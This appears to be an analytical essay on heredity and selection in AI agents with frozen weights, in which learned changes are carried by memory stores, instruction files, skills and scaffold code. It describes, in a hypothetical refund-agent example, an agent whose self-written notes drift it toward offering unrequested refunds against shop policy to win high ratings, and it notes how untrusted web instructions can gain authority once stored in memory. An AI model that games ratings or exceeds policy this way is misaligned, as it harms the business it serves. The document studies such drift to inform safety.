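# Heritable variation through memory, prompts and scaffolds in AI agents with frozen weights

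## What is frozen in an AI agent and what is not

An AI agent is a program that uses a trained model to pursue a goal over many steps, opening files, visiting websites or handing work to other agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) specifies that an agent does this "with little to no human oversight", and defines the model as the program inside it that turns inputs into outputs. Most current agents run on large language models. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey that draws on 683 papers, notes that the numerical parameters of these models usually stay fixed after deployment. Developers who want an agent to learn while in use therefore often let it update something else, such as its memory, skills or workflow.

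An agent with frozen weights can behave differently in October than it did in March. Whether the weights still usefully limit that change depends on exactly what they fix.

### Weights, calls and scaffolds

The parameters, or weights, of a language model are numbers that determine how it turns input text into output text. Large models have billions of them. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the model's output with a target and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. To generate a response, a computer uses the trained weights to calculate a probability for every token (a word or fragment of a word) that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the response is complete. This does not change the weights, however many times the model is used. A deployed model is therefore normally frozen, unless an operator trains it further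 or attaches an adapter (a small set of additional trained weights).

A model with frozen weights keeps no memory of its previous call. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the company's interface as stateless, so the developer resends the whole conversation with every request. A beta feature lets the server hold the conversation, but a thread expires five minutes after its last request. Developers may also insert earlier replies that the model never produced. In any one call, the model's only record of the past is the text supplied with it. This text, which includes instructions, history and any notes, is called the context.

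The scaffold, which many papers call the harness, turns separate calls into an agent. *SIA* (2026) counts among its parts the system prompt (text that precedes every call), the code that carries out tool requests, and the code that extracts an answer from the model's output. The term also covers the handling of memory. A typical loop runs like this:

- The scaffold assembles a context from the task, the standing instructions and whatever notes it has loaded.
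- The model produces text, which may contain a request to use a tool, for example to search an order database.
- The scaffold runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again.
- The loop stops when the model gives a final answer or the scaffold reaches a limit.

An episode is one such run, starting from a fresh context. The context grows during the episode and disappears afterward, except for any part that was saved.

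An agent's behavior depends on its scaffold as well as its model. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's policy, its rule for choosing the next action, by both the underlying model and the context it receives. The policy can therefore change with the context even if the model stays the same. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) makes a related argument against safety tests that put questions to a model without a scaffold. Inside a scaffold, the model gets different inputs, produces different kinds of output and interacts with an environment, so testers should not simply assume that it will behave as it did in the test.

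Developers also have a commercial reason to work on this outer layer. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Externalization in LLM Agents* that many of the largest gains in reliability come from changes to what surrounds the model. Their example is a coding agent that has to add a feature to a large repository. The task becomes easier for the same model when it has a project memory, written conventions and a harness that orders the steps and checks the outputs.

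### Five carriers outside the weights

A carrier is anything stored outside the weights that can pass a learned change to a later episode or another copy of the agent. Five kinds cover most current systems. They differ in who writes them, when they reach the model and which copies share them.

The memory store is the most familiar part of an agent that is not frozen. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes it as a collection of text documents that the agent accesses as a folder. The agent writes to it with ordinary file tools, and developers can fill it in advance or correct it. At the start of a session, the context contains only a short description of the folder, and a file's contents are added when the agent opens it. A developer can attach one store to many sessions, with or without write permission, and what one session writes is then available to the others. Anthropic's *Built-in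 memory for Claude Managed Agents* advertises this as agents that "share what they've learned with each other".

A stored note has no effect on an agent until a search step selects it as relevant to the current task and pastes it into the context, which may be months later. Chen and colleagues therefore distinguish a stored object from its capacity to influence later behaviour. AgentNet, a retrieval mechanism, saves records of successful and failed tasks and brings back the relevant ones when a new task arrives. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) used it in their experiments on memory in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. The agent, its users and strangers on the web may all have contributed to the index, and the search code determines which contributions the model reads. All agents that query the same index draw on the same records, though different queries retrieve different ones.

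Self-written prompts and instruction files need no search. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, loads a file named CLAUDE.md at the start of every session. People usually write this file, but a command can draft it from the existing code, and the agent will add a line on request. A team shares the project's file through version control, which programmers use to synchronise their code, so every colleague's copy of the agent starts with the same text. Claude Code also writes itself notes based on corrections and preferences. The first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the notes' index, whichever is less, load at the start of each conversation, and the files stay on one machine. The model may not follow either kind of text, so an operator who wants to guarantee a rule has to put it into code.

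Tools and skills hold procedures. Agent Skills' *What are skills* defines a skill as a folder containing a written instruction and, optionally, scripts, templates and reference material. At startup the agent loads only the name and description of each skill, and it opens the full instruction when a task matches. A person, an outside developer or the agent itself may write a tool or skill, and some systems create a tool during one task and keep it for later ones. Anyone can copy a skill's folder to another agent. Unlike a memory, which records what happened, a skill prescribes what to do, and its scripts run as code without the model deciding anew at each line.

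The remaining part is the scaffold's own code, which developers normally write. It loads when the program starts, and every copy on the same release runs it. Some agents edit it too. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes adding a tool, which changes the operations available to an agent, from changing its architecture, which alters the order of steps, the control flow or the coordination among several agents. Either edit may consist of a few lines of code, but an architectural edit affects every task that passes through the altered step.

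Content can also gain influence as it moves from one carrier to another, even when its wording stays the same. Chen and colleagues trace an instruction to choose the fastest option for a user even if it costs more. On a web page, the instruction is an untrusted claim. In long-term memory, it becomes that user's preference, and as a workflow policy, it can route many later tasks.

### A refund agent in three episodes

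Shao and colleagues illustrate the problem with a customer-service agent that comes to associate refunds with good ratings and then offers refunds nobody requested. *ANCHOR* (2026) includes a test prompt containing memory entries of this kind, and *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark for harmful changes in agent memory, lists a similar case. The customers in the composite example below come from these papers, but the sequence and the agent's notes are hypothetical.

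The agent's notes are empty when the first episode starts. A customer complains that a package is late, the agent grants a refund, and the customer gives a score of 100 out of 100. Before the episode ends, the agent writes in its notes that customers rate refunds highly.

The second episode starts with a fresh context, and the scaffold loads that line into it. This customer only wants to know the return policy. Without the note, the model would probably explain the policy. The note makes a refund more likely, and the agent issues one and scores 99. The agent then revises its note to say that it should offer a refund early, because that is the quickest way to satisfy a customer.

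In the third episode, a customer who has signed for the goods asks what kind of refund to request. The agent grants a full refund, although the shop's policy does not provide for one in this case.

Nobody attacked this agent, and the first note accurately summarized the ratings, but the ratings measured how pleased customers were and left out the shop's interest. The model applied the same function from context to probabilities in all three episodes. If the note is deleted and the rest of the context stays the same, those probabilities return to what they were. If the note is copied into a second agent that never dealt with these customers, that agent may lean towards refunds as well.

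### The update rule

Gao and colleagues write the general step as a function that takes the current agent, the record of what it did and the feedback it received, and returns the next agent. Their version allows the model to change along with everything else. For an agent with frozen weights it splits in two. Let θ stand for the weights, Sₜ for everything stored outside them at the start of episode t, τₜ for the record of the episode and rₜ for the feedback, which may be a score, a written comment or the agent's own assessment. Then:

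Sₜ₊₁ = f(Sₜ, τₜ, rₜ)

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ

The stored state enters the first line both directly and through τₜ, because what the agent did in the episode depended on its notes. A state can therefore help produce the evidence that confirms it. In the refund case, the note made a refund more likely, the refund earned a high score, and the high score strengthened the note.

Chen and colleagues divide the function f into three steps: proposing candidate updates, selecting one or none of them, and committing the choice. After the first refund, for example, the agent could instead have written that customers dislike late packages, which was equally true but would have affected its later behavior differently. In many systems the same frozen model drafts the note, so the weights influence the direction of change even though the change is not stored in them. Parts of f may also belong to the state. *Safety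 in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a module that rewrites the logic the agent uses to make its changes. The rule itself can then change over time, so it should be written as fₜ rather than f.

An update counts only if it lasts. Gao and colleagues exclude transient instruction-following from their definition of a self-evolving agent. The same restriction distinguishes behavioural drift, a lasting change from how an agent behaved when it was first approved, from ordinary variation within one conversation.

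### Three conditions for natural selection

A rule of this form describes change, and change need not be evolution in the biologist's sense. Evolution by natural selection has three conditions:

- Variation: the members of a population differ from one another.
- Heredity: descendants resemble their ancestors in those differences because of what the ancestors passed on.
- Differential reproduction: some variants leave more descendants than others because of those differences.

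The three conditions are stated without reference to genes or weights. Engineers already use the same vocabulary for AI agents. *Self-Evolving Software Agents* (2026), for example, proposes a module that revises an agent's knowledge, goals and actions through a cycle of "variation, selection, and inheritance". A system described this way may still not meet the conditions, and heredity in particular needs a more exact test than one sentence can provide.

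The single refund agent's notes change and persist, but one agent revising one file is closer to learning than to natural selection. A company could instead run a hundred copies of the agent on the same model, each with its own notes, and every month replace the notes of the worst-rated copies with those of the best-rated. The notes would then vary across a population, and ratings would influence which notes were copied more.

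### The freezing argument

Many people's first response is that an agent with fixed weights cannot drift very far. This freezing argument can rest on five different reasons, and someone can hold one without holding the others. For example, they could accept that notes copy perfectly and that ratings select among them, and still think the fixed model keeps the agent's conduct within bounds.

1. Only the weights pass to successors. On this view the weights are to an agent what the genome is to an animal. Notes and prompts belong to the experience of one individual, and a new instance starts without them, much as a child is born without its parents' scars. If the inherited part never changes, heredity has nothing new to transmit.

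2. Other state copies too badly to accumulate. This grants that text can pass from one agent to the next, but holds that each summary, paraphrase or partial retrieval loses something. If 90 per cent of a learned change survived each transmission, and the losses compounded evenly, about 35 per cent would remain after ten transmissions and 12 per cent after twenty. Errors would then wash out improvements and harmful habits alike before either could build on itself.

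3. Without training, variants neither build up nor undergo selection. Training makes an enormous number of small corrections and keeps the ones that reduce error. An agent that merely edits its notes has no comparable process behind it. Its edits might scatter in all directions, or stop after a few obvious lessons, and nothing would reliably favour one variant over another.

4. A fixed model bounds conduct whatever it reads. The weights fix a function from contexts to probabilities. Text can choose a point within the range of that function but cannot extend the range, so skills that the model lacks stay out of reach, and refusals that training has built in should hold under any notes. Unlike the three reasons before it, this one allows evolution to take place and limits where it can go.

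5. A model upgrade or a reset clears the rest. Operators replace models and can return an agent's stored state to an earlier or empty version. Drift might then be real, heritable and even harmful for a while, yet have too little time to go far before someone ends the lineage and starts again from an approved state.

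## When stored text counts as inheritance

If an agent passes only its weights to its successors, freezing the weights leaves those successors nothing new to inherit. Whether the weights are all it passes on depends on what counts as inheritance. Biologists' standard definition places few limits on the material that carries an inheritance but is fairly strict about cause. Stored text fits this definition better than the comparison between weights and a genome suggests.

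### What heredity requires

Biologists most often cite the three conditions for natural selection as the geneticist Richard Lewontin stated them in *The Units of Selection* (1970). The first two are variation and differential reproduction. The third is that fitness is heritable, meaning that how much parents contribute to future generations must correlate with how much their offspring do. This is more specific than requiring offspring to resemble their parents.

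This third principle requires a correlation but doesn't specify its mechanism. Lewontin noted that a population would evolve whether the correlation came from ordinary genes, from material elsewhere in the cell or from culture. He also noted that any entities with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve.

Later versions corrected the wording, and Lewontin himself came to require only that offspring resemble their parents in the trait. As the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith explains in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007), a trait can evolve even when fitness is not heritable. If tall individuals have more offspring this generation and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller, even if height no longer affects how many offspring they have. Similarly, if operators copy the prompt that got the best ratings in March, the April agents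 will carry it, even if every prompt gets the same ratings in April.

Correlation alone is too broad a criterion for inheritance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inheritance Systems* distinguishes heredity, the reliable resemblance between parents and offspring, from inheritance, the causal process of transmission that accounts for it. The biologist John Endler, whose formulation Godfrey-Smith discusses, included a causal condition that the relationship between parents and offspring be at least partly independent of an environment they share. By this standard, a stored note counts as inheritance only if the descendant behaves like its ancestor because the note passed from one to the other.

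### Heritability in four invented agents

Selection for speed will make zebras faster on average only if faster-than-average parents tend to have faster-than-average offspring, to take an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober. Heritability puts a number on that tendency. Let Z be a parent's value for some trait and Z′ the average value among its offspring. Heritability is the slope of the line that best predicts Z′ from Z:

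h = Cov(Z′, Z) / Var(Z)

A ten-point difference between two parents reappears in full between their respective offspring if the slope is 1 and disappears if it is 0. Godfrey-Smith prefers this measure to one based on genetic variance because it requires no assumptions about genes.

Four hypothetical refund agents run on the same model with the same tools and differ in one line of their prompt. Each handles 100 test conversations, and its score is the number in which it offers a refund that nobody requested. Each agent then rewords its line for one successor, which handles the same conversations.

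| Line in the parent's prompt | Parent's score (Z) | Successor's score (Z′) |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the return policy first | 20 | 22 |
| Apologize, then explain the policy | 30 | 36 |
| Offer a refund if the customer is upset | 50 | 44 |
| Offer a refund early | 60 | 58 |

Both columns average 40. The parents deviate from that average by −20, −10, +10 and +20, and their successors by −18, −4, +4 and +18. The products of each parent's deviation and its successor's add up to 800, and the squares of the parents' deviations add up to 1,000. Dividing the first sum by the second gives a slope of 0.8, even though the agents' weights are identical.

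This number can be used to predict the effect of selection. If the operator keeps only the successors of the two highest scorers, the chosen parents average 55, which is 15 above the population average. The expected average of their successors is 40 + 0.8 × 15 = 52. Their average in the table is 51 because the chosen parents do not lie exactly on the line. Godfrey-Smith constructs a population in which this sort of mismatch cancels the response to selection entirely.

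He also takes up a case from the philosopher Robert Brandon in which inheritance is biased. Suppose every successor wrote a more cautious line than its parent and scored exactly 15 points lower. The slope would be 1, yet the successors of the top two would average 40, the same as the original population. This kind of bias seems quite likely when one model rewrites every note, so a high slope alone does not establish that the average score of a population of agents will change.

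If all four successors instead start with an empty prompt, they score about the same as one another and the slope drops to roughly zero, even though the weights were copied exactly.

A trait that depends on the weights alone has the same value in all four parents, so Var(Z) is zero and the slope is undefined. Mameli (2005), in *Inheritance of Features*, distinguishes the inheritance of features from the inheritance of differences. Successors inherit the ability to read French from the weights, but selection cannot act on it because they all have it. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, similarly concludes that a model that copies its own weight file replicates but cannot evolve, because an exact copy contains no variation. The comparison with a genome therefore counts against the freezing argument. Frozen weights are like the stretches of a genome that never vary, so if anything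 evolves in a population of such agents, it has to be something other than the weights.

### Resemblance without inheritance

An agent that keeps its notes from March to October resembles its earlier self, but this is not inheritance. *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2009) starts from three marks of reproduction: a new individual appears, it owes its existence mainly to particular earlier individuals, and it is broadly the same kind of thing as they are. Reloading a file meets none of these if we count agents in the ordinary way. Since every episode starts from a fresh context, one could instead count each episode as a new individual, and I see no rule against this in the biology.

 

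It gains little, though, because a chain in which each individual has exactly one successor contains no population for selection to work on.

Two agents' notes may also match because both agents read the same web page recommending quick refunds, even though neither transmitted anything to the other. Endler's condition excludes this kind of resemblance, which comes from a shared environment. An experimenter can test for it by swapping the two agents' notes with those of agents that behave differently, while leaving the web page unchanged. The notes carry the behavior if it changes when the notes are swapped.

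Common ancestry produces a third kind of likeness. All copies of a model share its weights and so share its manners, vocabulary and blind spots. But for selection, according to Godfrey-Smith, parent and offspring must be more alike than individuals picked at random from the two generations. Identical weights make every pair of agents more alike by the same amount, so they don't make a parent and its own offspring any more alike than other pairs.

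### Acquired changes and sideways transfer

The idea that children don't inherit their parents' scars assumes a barrier between what happens to a body and what it passes on to its offspring. Humans have something like this barrier because the cells that become eggs and sperm separate from the rest early in life. Many plants lack it. Godfrey-Smith points out, for example, that a mutation at the growing tip of an oak branch can enter that branch's pollen.

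His account of Pinot meunier, a champagne grape, is even closer to the case of agents. The vine differs from its relative Pinot noir through a mutation in the outermost of three cell layers at the tip of the shoot. Pollen and ovules come from the middle layer, so a seed would not carry the mutation. But growers have propagated the vine for hundreds of years from cuttings, which contain all three layers, so the mutation is passed on. Similarly, a new agent inherits stored text if it is copied from another agent together with its files, but not if it is started from the bare model.

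The mutation in the vine arose by accident, whereas an agent writes a note in response to what happened to it. Passing on changes acquired this way is called the inheritance of acquired characteristics, an idea usually associated with the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. This is the normal case for agents whose notes are copied, while animals have limited versions of it. An article in Nautilus describes how a toxin or nutrient can change a parent's body in ways that affect the development of its offspring.

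Some summaries of natural selection require variation to be random, which would rule out such notes. Godfrey-Smith omits this requirement, arguing that Darwinian evolution can work on directional or even adaptive variation, though selection then explains less of the result. That seems right for agents. If a model writes a note that already suits its customers, the way the model wrote it explains much of the fit, and selection among notes explains only the rest.

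Text can also pass between agents when neither descends from the other. Biologists call this kind of transmission horizontal, and transmission from parent to offspring vertical. Bacteria, for example, can pass genes for antibiotic resistance to unrelated neighbors. An agent can similarly pass on text through any file that another agent can read.

Horizontal transfer can make inheritance hard to detect by regression. Suppose the successor of the most cautious agent in the table discards its parent's line and copies "Offer a refund early" from the last agent, so that it scores 58 instead of 22. The slope falls from 0.8 to 0.08, even though the successor's conduct still depends on a line it received from another agent. An auditor who compared each agent only with its parent would miss that dependence.

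The route also affects how far a habit can spread. A habit passed on only vertically spreads as fast as the agents that have it multiply. If it is passed on horizontally, it can spread through a population even if no agent leaves successors, and it need not benefit the agents that pick it up.

### Limited and unlimited heredity

The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry also distinguished systems of inheritance by how much they can transmit. In limited heredity, the carrier can take only a few states, so evolution soon exhausts them. In unlimited heredity, there are too many possible states for a lineage ever to pass through them all. DNA allows unlimited heredity because its units can follow one another in any order, and Maynard Smith and Szathmáry put human language in the same category.

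A settings panel with ten on–off switches is a limited carrier, with 1,024 possible states. A note of 20 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, has 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences. Nearly all of these are gibberish, and many of the rest are paraphrases of one another, so far fewer notes are useful. There are still too many to exhaust, and notes can be longer. Evolution depends on how many differences in behavior the notes produce, and they produce differences only if the fixed model responds differently to different notes.

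Code is also unlimited, but random errors easily break it. Hintze tested this with small language models that had to reproduce a program. Each model wrote out the program as text, which was used to train the next model, and errors in the text served as mutations. In a genome that was almost all code, every observed mutation was fatal. One changed a file name, so the trained model was saved where the system did not look for it. Hintze then added 1,027 bytes of comments, which the computer ignores. In one viable mutant, the word "ever" in a comment had become "evs.". All 20 of its offspring carried the error, as did all 20 offspring of one of those.

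These models were retrained in every generation, so the experiment provides little evidence about agents with frozen weights. It does show that text can carry a small change through several generations. Natural-language notes are probably more like the comments than the code in that a misspelled word seldom stops an agent from running, but unlike comments, they can change what the agent does.

### Five hard cases

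Forking an agent with its memory is the easiest of the difficult cases. The parent is the agent as it stood when the operator copied it, and the offspring is the new copy, which receives the parent's whole stored state. The fork could also be seen as more of the same agent. Botanists have the same argument about strawberries, whose runners root and become new plants. Godfrey-Smith (2014), in *Philosophy of Biology*, allows that the answer may depend on context, since identical twins deserve two votes but may form a single unit in another sense.

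The dispute matters less for evolution than it seems to. Godfrey-Smith argues that strawberry plants meet the conditions for Darwinian change, whatever one calls the process, if they vary, pass on their traits and differ in how many new plants they send out. Forked agents that keep separate notes fit the same description. Forks that keep synchronizing their notes do not diverge, so it is more natural to count them as one agent running in several places.

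When many agents share a memory store, no agent is obviously the parent of another. They all read the same notes, so a new agent resembles all the others equally, and the store works like a common environment for the group. Inheritance occurs between stores when an operator copies one for a second team. The original store is the parent, and the copy is the offspring that inherits its notes.

Some stores also keep enough records to trace influence between individual agents. In *PRISM*, Mishra (2026) describes one that tags each note with its author, so a note can be traced horizontally from the agent that wrote it to the agent that reads it. Mishra reports that the share of retrieved notes written by other agents reached 0.74 by the 500th turn. This figure should be treated with caution because the same comparison gives 0.42 for a lone agent, which has no others to borrow from.

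Mishra also assigns each note a "fitness", the share of its retrievals that led to a well-rated response, and notes with above-average fitness gain confidence. But a note does not produce a second note by gaining confidence. This is closer to what Godfrey-Smith calls culling, where some members of a population last longer than others and none reproduce. He does not regard culling alone as a full case of natural selection.

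If an agent retrieves a note only sometimes, a copy of the agent can inherit the note without showing its effect. The parent is again the copied agent, and the offspring is the copy, which receives the whole note even if it never opens it. Suppose the search step finds the note in one task out of ten, and in those tasks the note raises the chance of an unrequested refund from 20 to 80 per cent. The average chance across all tasks then rises by only 6 percentage points, and a test that happens to include no tasks where the note is found will detect no inheritance.

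The effect of such a note can skip a generation. An agent that never meets a disappointed customer can still pass a refund note to a successor that does. Ferns regularly do something similar. Their spores grow into small, flat, often heart-shaped plants, whose offspring look like the familiar fern again.

Downloading a skill from a registry, an online collection from which agents install skills, creates a clear line of descent for the skill but not for the agent, which already existed and has only changed. The published folder is the parent, and the copy on the agent's disk is the offspring, which inherits the folder's instructions and scripts. The download is horizontal inheritance from another agent if that agent distilled the skill from its own experience, but a skill written by a person has no agent as its source. In either case, if the agent is later forked, it will pass the skill on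 vertically.

Godfrey-Smith finds a similar borderline case in prions, misfolded proteins that cause other proteins of the same kind to misfold. The second protein already existed and gets only its new shape from the first, so he calls this a very dubious case of reproduction, close to transformation.

The hardest case is a successor that reads its predecessor's bug tracker, a list of known software faults. The predecessor is the candidate parent, the successor is the candidate offspring, and the entries are what might have been inherited. If people wrote the entries, the two agents merely worked in the same environment, but if the predecessor wrote them, that environment carries its influence. An entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a biological parallel in which a butterfly feeds and lays her eggs on a nasty-tasting plant, and her offspring come to taste nasty because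 of the plant rather than her genes.

Even then, the successor may not resemble the predecessor. An entry that warns against a failed repair makes the successor do the opposite, so the regression slope could be negative. Godfrey-Smith notes that a population can still respond to selection in such cases, and suggests they may be common in culture, but he reserves the word "inheritance" for similarity. In that sense, a tracker transmits inheritance only when it leads the successor to repeat something, such as the predecessor's way of ranking faults. If an operator launched the successor without the predecessor's involvement, calling the predecessor its parent is also a stretch.

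### Whether agents or their notes reproduce

One objection is that heredity can only be a metaphor for agents, because it requires individuals that have offspring. Agents don't produce their own copies as animals produce young, since an operator or a script does the copying. Agents also lack clear boundaries, because one model may serve thousands of them at once and their files may be on several machines.

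Dependence on outside machinery is a weak reason for this objection, because viruses depend on it too. A cell infected with a retrovirus such as HIV makes both the genetic material and the protein of the new virus, which need not contain any matter from the old one. In *Scaffolded Development*, the philosopher James Griesemer defends an account of reproduction that requires material overlap between parent and offspring. Godfrey-Smith rejects that requirement because retroviruses need not meet it and clearly evolve.

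In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011), a set of reviews of Godfrey-Smith's book with his replies, Dennett imagines a couple whose genomes exist as letters in a computer. A program mixes them, a laboratory builds DNA from the result, and a child grows from an egg containing it. Dennett and Godfrey-Smith agree that the child is the couple's offspring, but Dennett thinks this is because information was transmitted, while Godfrey-Smith thinks it is because structure was re-created in a new generation. Copying an agent's memory folder to another server meets both criteria.

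It also matters little that stored text does not copy itself. Hintze requires self-replication for life, and gives bus schedules as an example of something that lacks it. Engineers still improve such schedules by copying, varying and selecting them. Selection can therefore work without self-replication, and the freezing argument is about selection rather than life.

The worry about boundaries is more serious. Godfrey-Smith asks only that we know "who came from who" and roughly where one individual ends and another begins. That is easy to tell for forks, but there may be no answer for agents that share a store.

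In those cases, the notes or prompts may themselves be the units that reproduce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* describes a distinction between replicators and interactors that goes back to the biologist Richard Dawkins and the philosopher David Hull. A replicator, such as a gene, gets copied. An interactor, such as an organism, interacts as a whole with its environment in a way that affects which replicators leave more copies. On this view, the line "Offer a refund early" is the replicator, and the agents that load it are interactors. One can count copies of the line across a hundred prompts without deciding how many agents there are.

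A strict replicator copies its structure faithfully, but agents often paraphrase their notes. Godfrey-Smith argues that evolution does not need strict replicators, because it is enough for offspring to resemble their parents more than they would by chance. How much of a note survives rewriting still affects how far a population of agents can evolve.

Moving to the level of notes also creates a problem. A polite greeting may spread only because it sits next to the refund line in a successful prompt. The greeting contributes nothing to that success, and Godfrey-Smith would say that selection acted on the refund line alone. Counting copies therefore cannot show which line improved the ratings. Finding out requires removing the lines one at a time and checking whether the ratings change.

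The claim that only weights pass to successors is true if every new instance starts from the model and a prompt that no earlier agent influenced, but not if operators start new instances from an old one's notes or let agents read what other agents have written.

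## How faithfully learned changes are copied

Learned changes can accumulate only if text is copied accurately enough, which depends mostly on whether a computer copies the file or a model writes it again. The freezing argument rests partly on the claim that the copying is too inaccurate.

### Copying a file and rewriting it

When an operator copies an agent's memory folder, or a programmer downloads a team's instruction file, the computer reproduces every character. Hardware can make errors, but checksums (short codes computed from a file's contents) catch nearly all of them, so the thousandth copy is as good as the first. By contrast, a model that summarizes its notes for a successor generates new text, so a fact is passed on only if the model includes it in each new summary.

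If a fact survives each rewrite with probability q, it survives n rewrites with probability qⁿ. With q = 0.9, the value assumed in the freezing argument, the probability of surviving eight rewrites is 0.43. An exact copy has q = 1, so copying adds no loss. If a company rewrites its agents' notes once a month and copies the result to a thousand agents, each fact still goes through only twelve rewrites a year.

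Experiments with agents suggest that lost facts can come back and that some facts are easier to lose than others. This arithmetic does not account for either.

### The error threshold

Selection can compensate for some copying errors. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how many, for molecules that copy themselves. Suppose the best variant has L units, copying gets each unit right with probability q, and the variant leaves σ times as many copies as its average competitor. A fraction q^L of those copies are perfect. The best variant persists only if

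σ × q^L > 1

Below this threshold, copying errors eliminate perfect copies faster than selection multiplies them. The population then becomes a mix of imperfect variants, even though the original would outperform any of them.

If the best note is copied twice as often as its competitors and each fact in it survives a rewrite with probability 0.9, selection can preserve a note of at most six facts. The limit rises to 68 facts at a probability of 0.99, and there is no limit if copying is exact.

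Eigen's model assumes that any copying error removes a variant's whole advantage. This is too strict for most agents, because a note with five correct facts out of six is usually still useful. But the model does show that the minimum fidelity evolution needs depends on how much has to stay intact and how strongly selection favors it.

### Liu's handoff experiment

In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) measured these losses in 56 small text worlds with hidden rules. One world has two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps indicate how to set the dials. One button starts a timed operation, and the other completes it if the dials are right and the agent has made one further move. The agent sees no explanation of these rules on the screen. It plays one "life" at a time and scores up to five marks. Each life starts from a different layout, so the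 agent can reuse the rules it has learned but not a memorized route.

Every world comes with a designer's note that states all its rules in at most 300 characters. A reference model reached the goal in 95.8 per cent of lives with this note and in 0.6 per cent without one. So if an agent's own 300-character note fails to help its successor, the length limit is not the reason.

Liu compared two ways of learning over eight lives. In one, a single agent played all eight and kept its full history. In the other, a chain of eight agents played one life each, and each received only a 300-character note from the agent before it. All six models did worse in the chain. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, averaged 1.96 marks with no information, 3.77 in the last four lives of the chain, and 4.41 in the same lives with its full history. The full history thus added 2.45 marks, and the chain missed 0.64 of them,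 or 26 per cent. Across the six models, this share ranged from 19 to 48 per cent. After eight generations, a chain did about as well as a single agent had done after four lives, or after two and a half to three lives for two of the models.

The chains kept between half and four-fifths of the gain, and their average score was still rising in the eighth life. This rules out the strongest claim, that rewritten text cannot accumulate anything.

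A chain differs from a single agent in that the agent changes, the history is reduced to 300 characters, and each writer works from the previous note. Liu used two further arrangements to separate the effects of these differences. The scores below are for GPT-6.1 Sol on the ten worlds where its loss was largest.

| Arrangement | What each player received | What the note's writer could read | Mean marks, lives 5–8 |
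|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of notes | A 300-character note | The previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| Chain with an open record | A 300-character note | The previous note and every life so far | 3.47 |
| Chain that passes on the record | The full record | No note | 4.29 |
| One agent | Its own full history | No note | 4.24 |

The score fell from 4.24 to 1.65, a total loss of 2.59 marks. Changing the agent did not lower the score. Compressing the record once lowered it by 0.82 marks, and compressing it repeatedly lowered it by another 1.82, which is 70 per cent of the total loss. Repeated compression accounted for 82 per cent of the loss for GPT-6 Astra, but only 40 per cent for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra, which was also worse at summarizing a full record.

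These percentages probably overstate the benefit of the full record somewhat, because Liu picked the worlds by their measured loss, and very low scores are partly due to bad luck that would not recur on a second attempt. On all 56 worlds, giving the writer access to the record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks that GPT-6.1 Sol lost, or about 61 per cent. The worlds are also small and artificial, and Liu does not claim that losses of this size would occur in real software work.

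### Why summaries of summaries lose so much

Some rules take several lives to work out. For example, an agent may have to compare a lamp under three dial settings to learn what the lamp means, and one life may show only one of those settings. An agent with the full history can compare all three observations. In a chain, each writer has seen only one of them, cannot tell that it matters, and uses the 300 characters for something else, so the observation is lost to every later agent.

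Liu's other results fit this explanation. GPT-6.1 Sol lost only 0.03 marks in the worlds that it solved within two lives when it kept its history, but 1.01 marks in those it solved after the fourth life or never. Asking writers to revise the inherited note, or to keep a ledger of confirmed and open points, barely helped. Increasing the note limit to 1,500 characters raised the score on the ten hardest worlds from 1.65 to 3.83 marks, presumably because a longer note has room for observations that nobody understands yet.

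Liu also graded the notes fact by fact. A fact that was right in one note was still right in the next 89 per cent of the time for GPT-6.1 Sol and 87 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, close to the 0.9 in the arithmetic above. The share of a world's facts that were correct in the notes still rose from 30 per cent after the first life to 50 per cent by the fifth, and stayed there, because the agents added correct facts as they lost others. Without these additions, GPT-6.1 Sol's eighth note would have contained about 44 per cent of the correct facts in its first.

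The chains could improve because each writer also supplied about 14 per cent of the missing facts from its own experience. If p is the share of facts that are correct in a note, losses and gains balance when 0.11 × p = 0.14 × (1 − p). This gives p = 0.56, near the 50 per cent that Liu observed. Imperfect copying therefore limits the share of facts that a chain can preserve correctly, and this limit rises if agents rediscover facts faster.

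A whole note is harder to keep intact than a single fact. The typical world has six facts, and if each has a 0.89 chance of surviving a rewrite, all six would survive about half the time (0.89⁶ ≈ 0.50). By Eigen's formula, a complete note would have to leave about twice as many copies as its competitors to persist.

### Drift toward what the learner already expects

Rewriting errors also tend to lean in a particular direction. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, analyzed chains in which each learner hears sentences from the previous learner, infers a language, and speaks it to the next. This process is called iterated learning. Each learner starts with a prior, P(h), which is the probability it gives to a language h before hearing anything. It updates this on the sentences d by Bayes' rule:

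P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

If each learner then picks a language at random in proportion to these updated probabilities, the chance of finding any given language far down the chain is its prior probability, whatever language the first speaker used. As Griffiths and Kalish put it, what the chain transmits will "ultimately come to mirror the minds of the learners". Hearing more sentences can slow this convergence but does not change the final probabilities.

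For example, suppose each agent infers a shop's rule from one example of its predecessor's behaviour. Before seeing the example, it gives a 20 per cent chance to "offer a refund early" and 80 per cent to "explain the policy first". The example matches the predecessor's rule nine times out of ten. If the first agent follows the refund rule, the second does so with probability 63 per cent, the third with 43 per cent and the fourth with 32 per cent. The probability eventually settles at the initial 20 per cent, whichever rule the first agent follows.

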